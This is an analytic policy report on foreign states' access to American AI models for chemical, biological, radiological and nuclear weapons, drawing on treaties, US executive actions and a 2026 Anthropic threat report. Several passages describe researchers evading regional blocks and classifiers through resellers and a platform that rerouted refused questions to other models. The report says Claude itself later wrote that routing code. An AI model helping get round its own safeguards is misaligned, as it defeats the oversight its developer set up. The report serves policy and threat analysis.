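# Foreign adversaries, American AI models and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

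## What are CBRN weapons, and how can a foreign state reach an American AI model?

Governments distinguish chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from guns and ordinary explosives, mainly because a small quantity can kill or contaminate on a scale that explosives cannot match. American companies build most of the world's strongest AI models, which can answer expert questions in chemistry, biology and physics. US officials fear that rival governments could use these models in weapons programmes. How justified that fear is depends partly on what those governments can already do without the models and how easily they could gain access to them.

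### Four kinds of weapon, three treaties

A chemical weapon causes harm through the toxicity of a substance, such as the chlorine and mustard gas used in the First World War. Nerve agents came later and kill in far smaller doses. A biological weapon is a bacterium, virus or other organism that causes disease, or a toxin that an organism makes, in a form meant for hostile use. Some diseases spread from person to person, so a biological attack can keep growing after the attacker has left and can reach the country that launched it. A radiological weapon, such as a "dirty bomb", scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It would probably kill few people but could make a district unusable for years. A nuclear weapon gets its energy from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei. The enriched uranium or plutonium it needs is much harder to obtain than the basic design.

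The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975. Under Article I, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or keep agents or toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", or the means to deliver them as weapons. Under Article II, they promise to destroy whatever they already had or turn it to peaceful use. The ban depends on purpose, so the same culture of anthrax can be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in a military one. The ban binds 189 countries but has no independent inspection body, as Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. Governments spent years negotiating a verification system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Members instead exchange information each year, which is a political promise rather than a legal duty. They submitted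 over 110 returns for 2024, according to the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025).

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans members from developing, making, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons, and requires them to declare and destroy any they hold. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, it has inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks declared sites, and a member that suspects an undeclared one can request a "challenge inspection". According to the U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024), the treaty had 192 members at the end of 2023. North Korea was not one of them. Both conventions cover toxins, so the United States cites the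 same Chinese research in its complaints about each.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 limits nuclear weapons but doesn't ban them. It recognizes five members, including Russia and China, as nuclear-weapon states. The other members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and has since tested nuclear weapons. No treaty of comparable importance covers radiological weapons.

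### Which states, and what Washington alleges

The US government has no single list of adversaries. The Commerce Department's *Determination of foreign adversaries*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, names China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. This list applies only to one executive order, on foreign technology in American communications and computing, and to the rules under that order. The Justice Department's *Determination of countries of concern*, also in the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to its rules on sensitive personal data. It is nearly identical but names Venezuela instead of Maduro. Being on either list is not evidence that a country has a weapons programme.

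In its compliance reports, which draw on American intelligence, the State Department distinguishes a "violation", where it has determined that a state broke its obligations, from a "compliance concern", where it has reason to suspect a breach but the facts or the law are too uncertain for a determination. Secondhand accounts can easily lose this distinction and overstate what the department has found.

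| State | Biological: U.S. State Department, April 2025, on 2024 | Chemical: U.S. State Department, April 2024, on 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Violation: offensive programme | Non-compliance: undeclared programme, and use |
| North Korea | Violation: offensive programme | No finding, since it is outside the treaty |
| China | Concern: toxin research; fate of its old programme unknown | Concern: no certification of compliance, because of research on toxins and drug-based agents |
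| Iran | Concern: dual-use work, and an intention it has not abandoned | Non-compliance: programme that includes drug-based incapacitating agents |

The most serious of these findings concerns Russia's biological weapons. The department asserts that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and can now produce and deploy agents for a range of military aims. The public evidence consists of decades of incomplete declarations, military sites closed to outsiders, and continuing renovation of an institute at Sergiyev Posad where Soviet scientists once turned viruses into weapons. All of this fits an offensive programme, but much of it would also fit a very secretive defensive one, so readers without a security clearance have to trust the department's conclusion. The department is just as definite about North Korea. It dates the country's biological weapons capability to at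 least the 1960s and says its scientists can edit genes.

The case against China is mostly about the past. The department asserts that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, and does not know whether Beijing ever got rid of it. It raises only a concern about the present, chiefly over military research on marine toxins. The China entry is also the only one of the four biological entries to mention AI. The department judges that the country "probably is capable" of using publicly available AI tools to advance work with weapons applications, but does not allege that anyone has done so.

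The department believes that Iran still intends to do offensive research, but does not say that it has a biological warfare programme. It believes Iran could use legitimate laboratories to make lethal agents if its leaders demanded it, but does not know whether those leaders have ordered anyone to preserve that option. The United States defines a state biological warfare programme as a "leadership-approved effort", so this uncertainty bears on whether Iran has one. The department's entry on Iran predates the American and Israeli military campaign against the country in 2026.

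The chemical evidence is firmer, at least for Russia, since it includes victims and samples. The State Department holds Russia responsible for two assassination attempts with Novichok nerve agents, in Britain in 2018 and against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020, and for using riot control agents against Ukrainian troops. Its 2024 report raised only a concern about other chemicals in Ukraine. A year later, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Nicole Shampaine* (2025), by the American ambassador to the OPCW, called Russia's use of the chemical weapon chloropicrin a clear violation. In another statement at the OPCW, the United States (2025) reported that an American laboratory had found chloropicrin in a mask filter from an attack in November 2024. In February 2026 five European governments accused Russia of having killed Navalny in prison with a frog toxin, after analysing samples from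 his body. FDD's *Russia’s Alleged Use of Chemical Weapon To Murder Alexei Navalny* (2026), a brief from a hawkish Washington think tank, adds that the US Secretary of State saw no reason to dispute the finding.

The public evidence about Iran and drug-based agents comes partly from military university documents that an anti-government hacker group posted in 2023. China denies using fentanyl for law enforcement. Together with Iran, Russia and Syria, it has argued that the chemical weapons treaty lets each member choose its own policing methods. Part of the dispute is therefore about what the treaty permits, which more intelligence would not settle.

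### What kind of model, and what it might add

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the largest versions of Claude, GPT or Gemini. A biological AI model is a narrower tool that scientists use to predict or design molecules. Its developers train it mainly on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, rather than on human language. The best known is AlphaFold, which predicts the shape of a protein. Training either kind of model produces a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

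A company can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access to the answers. On those servers it can also run classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and block those in forbidden areas. Alternatively, the company can publish the weights, which makes an open-weight model that anybody can run and change. The published weights do not include the classifiers.

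Much of the material a classifier judges is dual-use research, whose results can serve both peaceful ends and weapons. A study of how a virus enters human cells helps a vaccine developer and might help a weapons scientist, and the wording of a question rarely shows which of them is asking. Even with spies and satellites, the State Department acknowledges that it has trouble telling some permitted public health work in Iran from work that the treaty forbids.

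Uplift is how much more a person or group can do with an AI model than without it. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Marginal uplift is often more useful for policy. It is the gain from one model over the best alternative available to the user, whether a textbook, an experienced colleague or another country's model. If the US government keeps an American model out of a weapons laboratory, the laboratory loses only the marginal uplift.

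### Five routes to an American model

When a state researcher uses a model through an account or a middleman, the model stays on servers controlled by the developer or its partners, who can still cut the user off. If the state uses published weights, stolen weights or a distilled copy, it can run the model on its own machines, where no outsider can see the questions. Where the model runs largely determines who can stop each kind of use.

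**An ordinary account.** The researcher signs up and asks the model questions. The developer is the main barrier. It can refuse customers in certain countries, run classifiers, and close an account when the pattern of questions looks suspicious. But a customer can get around a country ban with a false address, and a scientist who asks ordinary questions is hard to notice. Anthropic did find cases of biological misuse, which it reported in September 2026. Some intruders steal access instead of signing up. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a business's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The customer and its software suppliers are the first defence against this kind of theft, because the traffic looks to the developer like a paying client's.

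A foreign state can reach a model through **a reseller**, which buys access and sells it on, or **a front company**, which conceals who directs it. Either way, the developer has a contract with a firm that looks acceptable rather than with the real user. The developer and the cloud companies that host its models can require resellers to identify their customers. The government can help more here than with a single account, because intelligence agencies may know who controls a firm, and the Commerce and Treasury Departments can restrict or forbid dealings with it by name.

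When a developer publishes a model's weights, a foreign laboratory can download and run the model without the developer's knowledge. The developer, or a government with the legal power to intervene, can prevent this only before release. Afterwards, many people will have copies, and a recall would work only on those willing to comply.

**Stolen weights.** A state can steal the weights of a model that its developer meant to keep private. The safeguards against this are the developer's computer security and staff checks, the operators of its data centres, and American counter-intelligence. Few terrorist groups could manage such a theft, but intelligence services routinely steal proprietary technology. One group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. Running a large model requires advanced chips, so governments that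 control chip exports may still be able to stop a thief from using the stolen weights.

A foreign developer can copy some of an American model's abilities through **distillation**, which means training its own model on the American model's answers. This takes a great many answers, which the foreign developer has to get through accounts or resellers, so the American developer may notice the volume and cut off access. If the American developer fails to stop it, the foreign developer ends up with its own model weights. How much dangerous knowledge the copy acquires is uncertain and depends on what the foreign developer asked the original model.

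### A state programme and a lone attacker

Most public work on AI and these weapons concerns terrorist groups, or individuals who could not build such a weapon unaided, rather than states. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard study of biological threats (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), describes the usual worry that capabilities once limited to state-sponsored programmes are reaching new actors, partly through AI. Here, state programmes are the standard that an amateur might now approach. Even a well-designed experiment on whether a model helps beginners may therefore provide very little evidence about whether it would help a state such as Russia.

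A state programme is a weapons effort that a government runs or funds, with trained staff, laboratories and money. It can buy equipment through respectable institutes and continue through years of failure. A lone attacker usually lacks practical laboratory skill, must obtain materials without alerting the police, and may get only one attempt. A model that explains the basics could help that person a lot but would barely help an institute with decades of experience. To help the institute much, a model would have to do what its specialists cannot, or do their work much faster. States also vary, and a poor or isolated one may have good microbiologists but lack related expertise that a model could supply.

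The incentives also differ. A government has territory and trade to lose, so the threat of retaliation or sanctions can restrain it, but will not restrain someone who expects to die in the attack. The line between the two is not always clear, though. A scientist at a military university who questions an American model may be working on a weapon, a defence against one, or a journal paper, and an observer cannot tell which from the employer's name.

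Anthropic argues that AI has already closed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored hacking operations and individual hackers. Hacking is about the most favourable case for that argument, because the product is software, which a model can write and run. Making a weapon that depends on living cultures, controlled chemicals or enriched uranium still requires a laboratory or a plant, where a government's staff and equipment matter as much as they ever did.

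## How did AI-enabled weapons become a national security question in Washington?

Much of the early alarm about AI and CBRN weapons came from the AI industry. Technology leaders spent several years warning policymakers that public tools such as ChatGPT might make these weapons easier to develop, as Zarka (2026) recounts in *Revolution or Evolution*, a paper from a non-proliferation centre in Vienna. Zarka thinks some of the warnings may have been overstated, but that they exposed how little diplomats and policymakers knew about the subject.

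When the White House first acted on AI-enabled weapons in October 2023, it worried mainly about amateurs. By July 2025 it was writing about foreign adversaries, although its list of dangerous capabilities had hardly changed.

### Biden's order and the non-expert

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on October 30, 2023. Its central term was "dual-use foundation model", defined as a model that had at least tens of billions of parameters (weights), was trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, and worked in many contexts. The model also had to perform well at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order listed three examples of such tasks: "substantially lowering the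 barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons; powerful automated hacking; and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

The CBRN example covers only help to "non-experts," so a model that greatly helped experienced weapons scientists but did not help beginners would not fit it. Such a model might still meet the general test of a serious risk to security.

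Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence, to make developers report their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests to the Commerce Department. Until the government issued its own testing guidance, they also had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model made biological weapons easier for "non-state actors" to develop, acquire and use. The interim rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

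Order 14110 mentioned foreigners mostly in connection with hacking. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, and to make their foreign resellers check customers' identities. The stated reason was "malicious cyber-enabled activity". The part of the order on CBRN threats named no foreign state. It commissioned a Homeland Security report on AI and these weapons and a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity. It also made federal research money conditional on buying synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders.

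In its full report, released in June 2024, the Department of Homeland Security warned that widespread access to advanced AI might improve the ability of "malign actors" to plan and carry out CBRN attacks, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). The Bloomberg story opens with "adversaries", which readers in Washington tend to take to mean foreign governments, but the department was less specific. Barr (2024), in *Emerging AI technologies make it easier for bad actors*, an ABC News story on excerpts released that April, quotes the department as acknowledging that it was unclear how far nation states or groups would use such tools. Mary Ellen Callahan, the official responsible, said in GZERO's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat* that AI would lower barriers "for all actors".

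The report's recommendations, which were not binding, did not depend on nationality either. According to Nextgov's *DHS report details AI's potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024), the department wanted developers to keep sensitive chemical and biological data out of public training sets. It also wanted closer oversight of laboratories that customers can operate remotely, and federal guidance on how developers release biological AI models.

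### The memorandum and the foreign state

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Biden signed on October 24, made foreign governments a central concern. It warned that other governments almost certainly want to obtain American advances in AI and use them for their own security goals. It said competitors had used research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and hacking to collect American science. Biden asked the intelligence agencies to look harder for such threats. He also asked the committee that reviews foreign investments to consider whether a deal would expose the techniques behind powerful AI.

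A different section of the memorandum deals with weapons. It told the AI Safety Institute, a new body inside the Commerce Department's standards agency, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and models that act maliciously on their own. Neither section of the public text says that a foreign state would use an American model to build a CBRN weapon, though the memorandum's classified annex, on countering adversaries' use of AI, may well make that connection.

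### What Trump repealed and what he kept

Donald Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The rescission ended the duty to report test results, including those on biological weapons.

On June 3 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had come in "under the guise of national security", and promised that CAISI would keep commercial AI secure to "our national security standards".

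| Subject of testing | AI Safety Institute, October 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Yes | Yes |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yes | Yes |
| Models acting autonomously | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Privacy, discrimination, free expression | Yes, "as appropriate" | Not mentioned |
| Adversaries' AI systems | Not mentioned | Yes |

Lutnick called the subjects he kept "demonstrable risks" and introduced them with "such as", so CAISI may still test for others. Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, saw the institute's core mission continuing with support from both parties in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities,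 Not Semantics*. MacKenzie has the better case on CBRN weapons, since that testing continued, but Carvao is right about much of the rest.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) followed in July. Its passage on testing (archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks in hacking and in the development of CBRN weapons and explosives. It puts CAISI in charge of testing for these risks, in partnership with developers. It also says the risks in American models "are likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have.

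That sentence comes closer than anything else in these public documents to connecting foreign states with CBRN weapons made with AI. But the adversary it describes has its own model, a danger that keeping American models out of foreign hands would not address. Testing an American model is a kind of early warning about what the adversary's model might be able to do.

The plan's biosecurity passage returns to "malicious actors", who might use AI to find new ways of making harmful pathogens. The plan would require every institution with federal research funding to use DNA suppliers that screen orders and customers, and would enforce this rather than take an institution's word. It also calls for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* traces the funding condition from Biden's order, which created it but is no longer in force, through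 Trump's Executive Order 14292 to the plan.

### Why the weapons argument survived

The documents show what Trump's officials kept, but contain only hints about why. One likely reason is that the parties disagree about whether government should address bias or misinformation at all, but both oppose helping people make nerve agents. In the same plan that called for testing AI models for weapons risks, officials told the standards agency to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk.

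Weapons testing was also easy for the new administration to support. The tests were voluntary, so they did not conflict with its promise to free companies from regulation, and they produced intelligence about what rivals might soon be able to do. DNA screening had supporters in biosecurity who would have wanted it even if AI did not exist. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, from the law firm Steptoe, predicted some new rules on national security grounds, which might address several of the old safety issues "from a national security lens". If that was right, people who cared about AI safety for other reasons had an incentive to describe their concerns as security concerns.

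Biden's policy survived only in part. He had required companies to disclose what they found about biological weapons, whereas Trump's plan invited them to cooperate. Companies therefore had more freedom in 2025 than in 2023 to withhold results they disliked.

### The case for denial, premise by premise

The argument for keeping American models away from foreign weapons programmes needs four premises, which none of these documents sets out together:

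1. Adversaries want CBRN weapons.
2. American models would help them to get such weapons, or better ones.
3. The United States can deny them those models.
4. Denial costs less than the harm it prevents.

The State Department's findings firmly support the claim that Russia and North Korea want these weapons, but offer much weaker support for the claim that China wants them now. A government that wants a weapon may still never ask an American model about it, so a separate question is whether anyone has caught state-linked researchers doing so.

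Official reasoning is weakest on the claim that the models would help foreign adversaries. The tests that Biden's order required concerned non-state actors, and his definition concerned non-experts. Neither shows how much a model would add to the work of an institute with decades of experience, or for which of the four kinds of weapon.

Whether the United States can deny a foreign state access to American AI models depends on how the state tries to get it. The open questions are whether a company can recognise a weapons scientist using an ordinary account, whether export law covers a model that a foreigner uses by subscription, and what is left to control once a developer has published a model's weights or a rival has copied its abilities.

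Denial mainly harms people who have nothing to do with weapons, such as foreign customers and biologists whose ordinary questions look alarming. It may also provoke rivals, who could see it as a hostile act and arm faster. How large are these harms, and who should bear them?

Roughly, denial is worthwhile if

*p × u × d × H > C*

where *p* is the chance that a state attempts such a weapon and turns to an American model, *u* is how much the model raises its chance of success, *d* is the share of that help which denial really removes, *H* is the harm from success, and *C* is the cost of denial. If any of the first three is zero, denial achieves nothing, however terrible the weapon. If none is zero, a large enough *H* can justify almost any cost. This makes the argument powerful, and also hard to answer with evidence that the risk is merely small. *H* is also harder to define for a state than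 for a terrorist, because governments build many weapons that they never use but that still change how other countries treat them.

The "preview" sentence in the Action Plan weakens the case for denial. Because *u* counts only marginal uplift, it shrinks towards zero if adversaries will soon have comparable models of their own. Denial would then delay them at most until they catch up. That delay could still be valuable if the United States used it to prepare vaccines, detectors and DNA screening.

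### What the security framing changes in practice

The national security framing affects who tests the models. Under Biden's memorandum, the AI Safety Institute led unclassified tests for biological and chemical risks, while the Energy Department, which looks after the nuclear arsenal, led on nuclear risk. The memorandum gave classified tests for hacking to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Civilians have kept a large role, since CAISI remains in the Commerce Department. But the security agencies' share has grown. Under Executive Order 14409, from 2026, the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

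Classifying tests of AI models also limits what the public can learn. Some secrecy is unavoidable in tests for nuclear threats, which may draw on "restricted data", the legal category for secret information about nuclear weapons. But the memorandum also asked the Energy Department, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute to plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats. The plan had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for offensive weapons work. That risk is real because whether work is allowed under the Biological Weapons Convention depends on its purpose, which outsiders cannot judge when the tests are secret.

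Secrecy makes sense for a test that might reveal how to make a weapon, but it also means that the best evidence on whether models help weapons scientists may never reach independent scientists who could find mistakes in it. The memorandum required yearly reports on the tests to the president but not to the public. To judge whether the threat justifies the controls, readers therefore have to trust officials who also run the controls, much as they do with the State Department's findings on Russia.

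The most practical change is who comes under suspicion. If the danger is an amateur, a company should watch for people asking for help they have no good reason to need, wherever they live. If it is a foreign state, the warning signs become nationality, employer and ownership, and an expert with a plausible reason to ask may look more suspicious than a confused beginner. Each approach misses threats the other would catch. Screening by country would miss a domestic attacker, and a test built around beginners could pass a model that is useful only to specialists.

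In his 2023 order, Biden promised to promote AI safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". The Action Plan instead has a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies that discuss AI rules. Some cooperation with China on biological risks might reduce the danger more than another restriction would, but it is harder to propose in a document that treats China mainly as the opponent in a race.

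### The same argument for speed

National security is also used as an argument for releasing American models faster and spreading them more widely. The argument predates the Trump administration. Biden's memorandum warned that without "responsible speed" the government risked losing ground to strategic competitors. *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum* (2024), issued the same day, called keeping the lead in the most advanced models vital to national security. Paul Scharre, a researcher at a Washington defence think tank, observed in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024) that much of the memorandum was about falling behind competitors and speeding up the government's own use of AI. He wrote that the American lead was not worth much if American labs were only 18 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the Pentagon was five to ten years behind industry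 in adopting AI.

Scharre argues convincingly that a model protects nobody until the Pentagon adopts it. An official who delays adoption in the name of security therefore also has to explain how the delay harms security.

The Trump administration extended the argument from the government's own use of AI to the whole world's. The White House plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. According to Axios's *White House releases AI action plan* (2025), the plan let industry move as fast as it wanted in the name of global competition. The administration also dropped Biden's AI Diffusion rule, which would have limited exports of advanced chips and of the strongest closed models' weights. In December 2025, Trump used similar reasoning at home. His order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal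 Register, 2025), begins by linking American leadership in AI to national security and "dominance across many domains".

The plan proposes to export American hardware, models and software together to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance". It argues that other countries will use AI whether or not America supplies it, and that if Washington holds back, they will buy from China and come to depend on it. If they build on American chips and models, American companies will earn the money to develop the next generation, and American practices will become the world's standards. The plan also sees "geostrategic value" in open-weight models because they could become global standards in business and research.

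This is plausible as an argument about trade and influence, but it doesn't show that wide release makes a CBRN attack less likely, and releasing open weights may make one more likely. The plan describes open models as free for "anyone in the world to download and modify", which includes a military institute in Russia or North Korea. It warns about adversaries' future weapons capabilities and also encourages publishing weights, without explaining how to reconcile the two.

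They can be compatible if the published models add little to what a state already has, or if comparable Chinese models are available anyway. An official would have to check this marginal uplift for each model and each kind of weapon. Hopkins raises a similar problem with the plan's proposal to explore sequencing the genomes of living things on federal land, partly to train biological AI models. She questions whether the data should be open if adversaries could use it to train more dangerous models.

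Supporters of speed and supporters of denial agree on some measures. Both can favour chip controls, which slow a rival's development of its own models without stopping American companies from selling access to theirs, and the Action Plan asks for stricter controls. Both also have reason to want the weights of the strongest closed models protected from theft. They disagree about models that an American company wants to sell or give away, because releasing one can both strengthen the country's position in the AI race and help a weapons programme.

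## What has been seen of state-linked researchers using American models?

Scientists with ties to rival governments use American AI models for biological research that could help a weapons programme, and some hide their identities to do it. Nobody has shown publicly that any of them was working on a weapon. Most of the evidence comes from a threat report Anthropic published on September 10, 2026. The company believes it is the first private firm to publish evidence that people may have misused its platform to develop biological weapons.

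The report is 154 pages long, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, and deals mostly with hacking, fraud, surveillance and propaganda. It covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, involving the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of distillation. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, so they don't represent typical misuse.

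### Five biological projects

| Research | Setting | Model | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Military research institute, state-sponsored grant | Not stated | Blocked a grant application, later edited research documents |
| Avian influenza | Credible institution, country not served | Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing for weeks |
| Orthopoxviruses (the smallpox and mpox group) | State-associated infectious disease laboratory | Opus 5 | Drafted a full grant application in about an hour |
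| Venom peptides (small proteins) | State-supported research programme | Not stated | Helped, largely without being blocked |
| Redesigned toxins | National public research programme | Not stated | Helped, largely without being blocked |

Anthropic did not name the countries or institutions, and it withheld most technical details. It describes the people involved as working scientists, says "we do not assert that they intended harm", and fears that naming them or their laboratories could endanger them. All of them got round Anthropic's regional block, its refusal to serve users in certain countries, and some did so through a reseller or a disguised account. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that the block covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

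The meaning of "state-linked" varies from case to case. Governments fund most academic virology everywhere, so a grant from a national research programme is weak evidence of a military purpose. Only the chikungunya project had a stated connection to a military institute. Anthropic describes no government tie for the influenza researcher beyond affiliation with a credible institution in a country where Anthropic does not offer its services.

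### What Claude refused and what it answered

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain that can last for months. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it a new or enhanced property. They wanted to study how the virus spreads and evades the immune system. They appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic says its classifier blocked every related exchange. The company investigated anyway because the subject and the institute together seemed alarming.

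The investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to American models. Many of the scientists were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. When Claude was likely to refuse a question, the platform sent it to a competitor's model. Gounder points out that Anthropic does not say which model this was or whether it answered. These details matter for judging the block, because a refusal achieves little if another company's model supplies the same help.

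Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the resellers' networks, and informed government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator regained access within days. Claude then wrote much of the code that the platform used to send biology questions to more permissive models. The classifier had stopped Claude from helping with the chikungunya project's funding application, but Claude later gave editorial help with documents from the project. Anthropic inferred from these documents that the research had gone beyond a proposal.

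The influenza researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The project concerned how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals and why it can cause severe disease outside the lungs. This knowledge could help health agencies recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also help someone create a dangerous strain, and a laboratory accident could do great harm. Anthropic judged that the plan was at a very early stage but amounted to research on a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, and that the group probably had physical access to virus samples.

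Anthropic says the researcher used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to its weakest class of models, because the classifiers on its stronger models block this subject. It estimates that the uplift was limited and mostly "clerical assistance in data analysis, study ideation and design". "Clerical" is an odd word for this, since suggesting and designing studies is a scientist's work, even when a weak model does it badly. The estimate may still be right, because neither model could do biology at an expert level, but it is weak evidence of what the same researcher would have gained from a newer model.

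Opus 5, a much stronger model, drafted the whole orthopoxvirus application, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. The project aimed to find viral genes that disable a host defence, and to confirm that removing one of them makes the virus less harmful in mice. Anthropic's classifiers allowed the work because its stated aim was to weaken the virus. But knowing which gene matters is just as useful to someone who wants to keep or strengthen that function.

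It is hard to tell how much this helped. Anthropic says how long the drafting took, but does not estimate the uplift or say whether the application was good or received funding. An experienced virologist could have written one without Claude, so the main benefit was probably saved time. Writing is probably a small part of the work for a laboratory with high-containment facilities and plans to use live viruses. Even so, saving weeks on each proposal could let a large institute try more ideas.

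In the two remaining cases, the researchers used Claude to work on toxins, which cannot spread from person to person. One researcher built an atlas of venom peptides and then a system to optimise them, with the stated aim of finding painkillers, antidepressants and other drugs. Some of the peptides act on targets involved in paralysis and derive from toxins whose export is restricted by members of the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinates controls on chemical and biological goods. Anthropic adds that international compliance assessments of the researcher's location raise concerns about this class of toxins and about the use of AI for biological weapons. The State Department's entry on China raises both, so China is an obvious guess, but Anthropic does not confirm it.

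The other researcher redesigned several toxins by computer, again mostly with medical aims. The work also covered part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a haemorrhagic fever virus. When writing quarterly progress reports with Claude, the researcher asked it to keep the descriptions of these agents vague. Anthropic treats this as a sign of concealment. A scientist might also be vague to protect unpublished results from rivals, though that would be odd in a progress report to a funder.

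Anthropic says its classifier let most of the toxin work through by design. The classifier is meant to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these researchers were experts designing new molecules that might become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone cannot distinguish work on medicines from work on poisons, and that companies should offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users they have checked. Its evidence supports the first conclusion well, because the classifier screened the text of these requests and that text had a legitimate purpose.

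### Thirty-five research efforts in thirty days

The five cases do not show how common such work is. Anthropic's search of 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" is a better guide. It counted about 35 separate research efforts. Most were routine civilian work, but some had notable potential for use in weapons as well as for peaceful ends. The company does not say how many had that potential, which institutions it counted as adversarial, or how it linked accounts to them.

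Anthropic found 35 efforts in a month, which shows that regional blocks do not keep these institutions away from Claude. The count is a minimum, because it leaves out anyone who hid well enough to avoid being identified. Most of the scientists Anthropic found were doing nothing alarming, so cutting off every such institution would mainly affect civilian researchers.

Anthropic says that state actors of concern are doing significant dual-use research, routinely evade its controls to use Claude for it, and often know that the work could be misused. It does not take the cases as evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

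Several press accounts contain mistakes that make the cases look more like weapons work than Anthropic's report does. Headlines said that Anthropic had "blocked" efforts to develop biological weapons, but in four of the five cases Claude answered most of what the researchers asked, and the company banned them later. McPhillips's CNN story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, describes all 35 research efforts as involving potentially concerning activity. Gounder, a physician who interviewed several experts about the report, writes that the orthopoxvirus researcher wanted to help the viruses dodge immune defences, but the application Anthropic describes proposed to weaken the virus by deleting a gene that helps it do so. She also writes that the influenza researcher was trying to adapt the virus to spread between people, while Anthropic mentions only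 mammals and animal models.

### Weapons developers, or scientists who want good tools?

Experts disagree about what the researchers were doing. Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, reviewed the report before its release. He called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, according to Volz's New York Times story *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Weber argued that the United States must deny Russian, Chinese and North Korean researchers access to such capable models because their countries are still developing prohibited biological weapons.

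Weber's statement goes beyond the published evidence in two ways. He calls these people weapons developers, which Anthropic does not, and he counts China among the countries with a prohibited programme, whereas the State Department raises only a concern about China. Weber spent years with access to secret intelligence, so he may know things that the public does not. But Volz reports only that Weber reviewed the document, and does not indicate that Weber saw the names or the conversations behind it.

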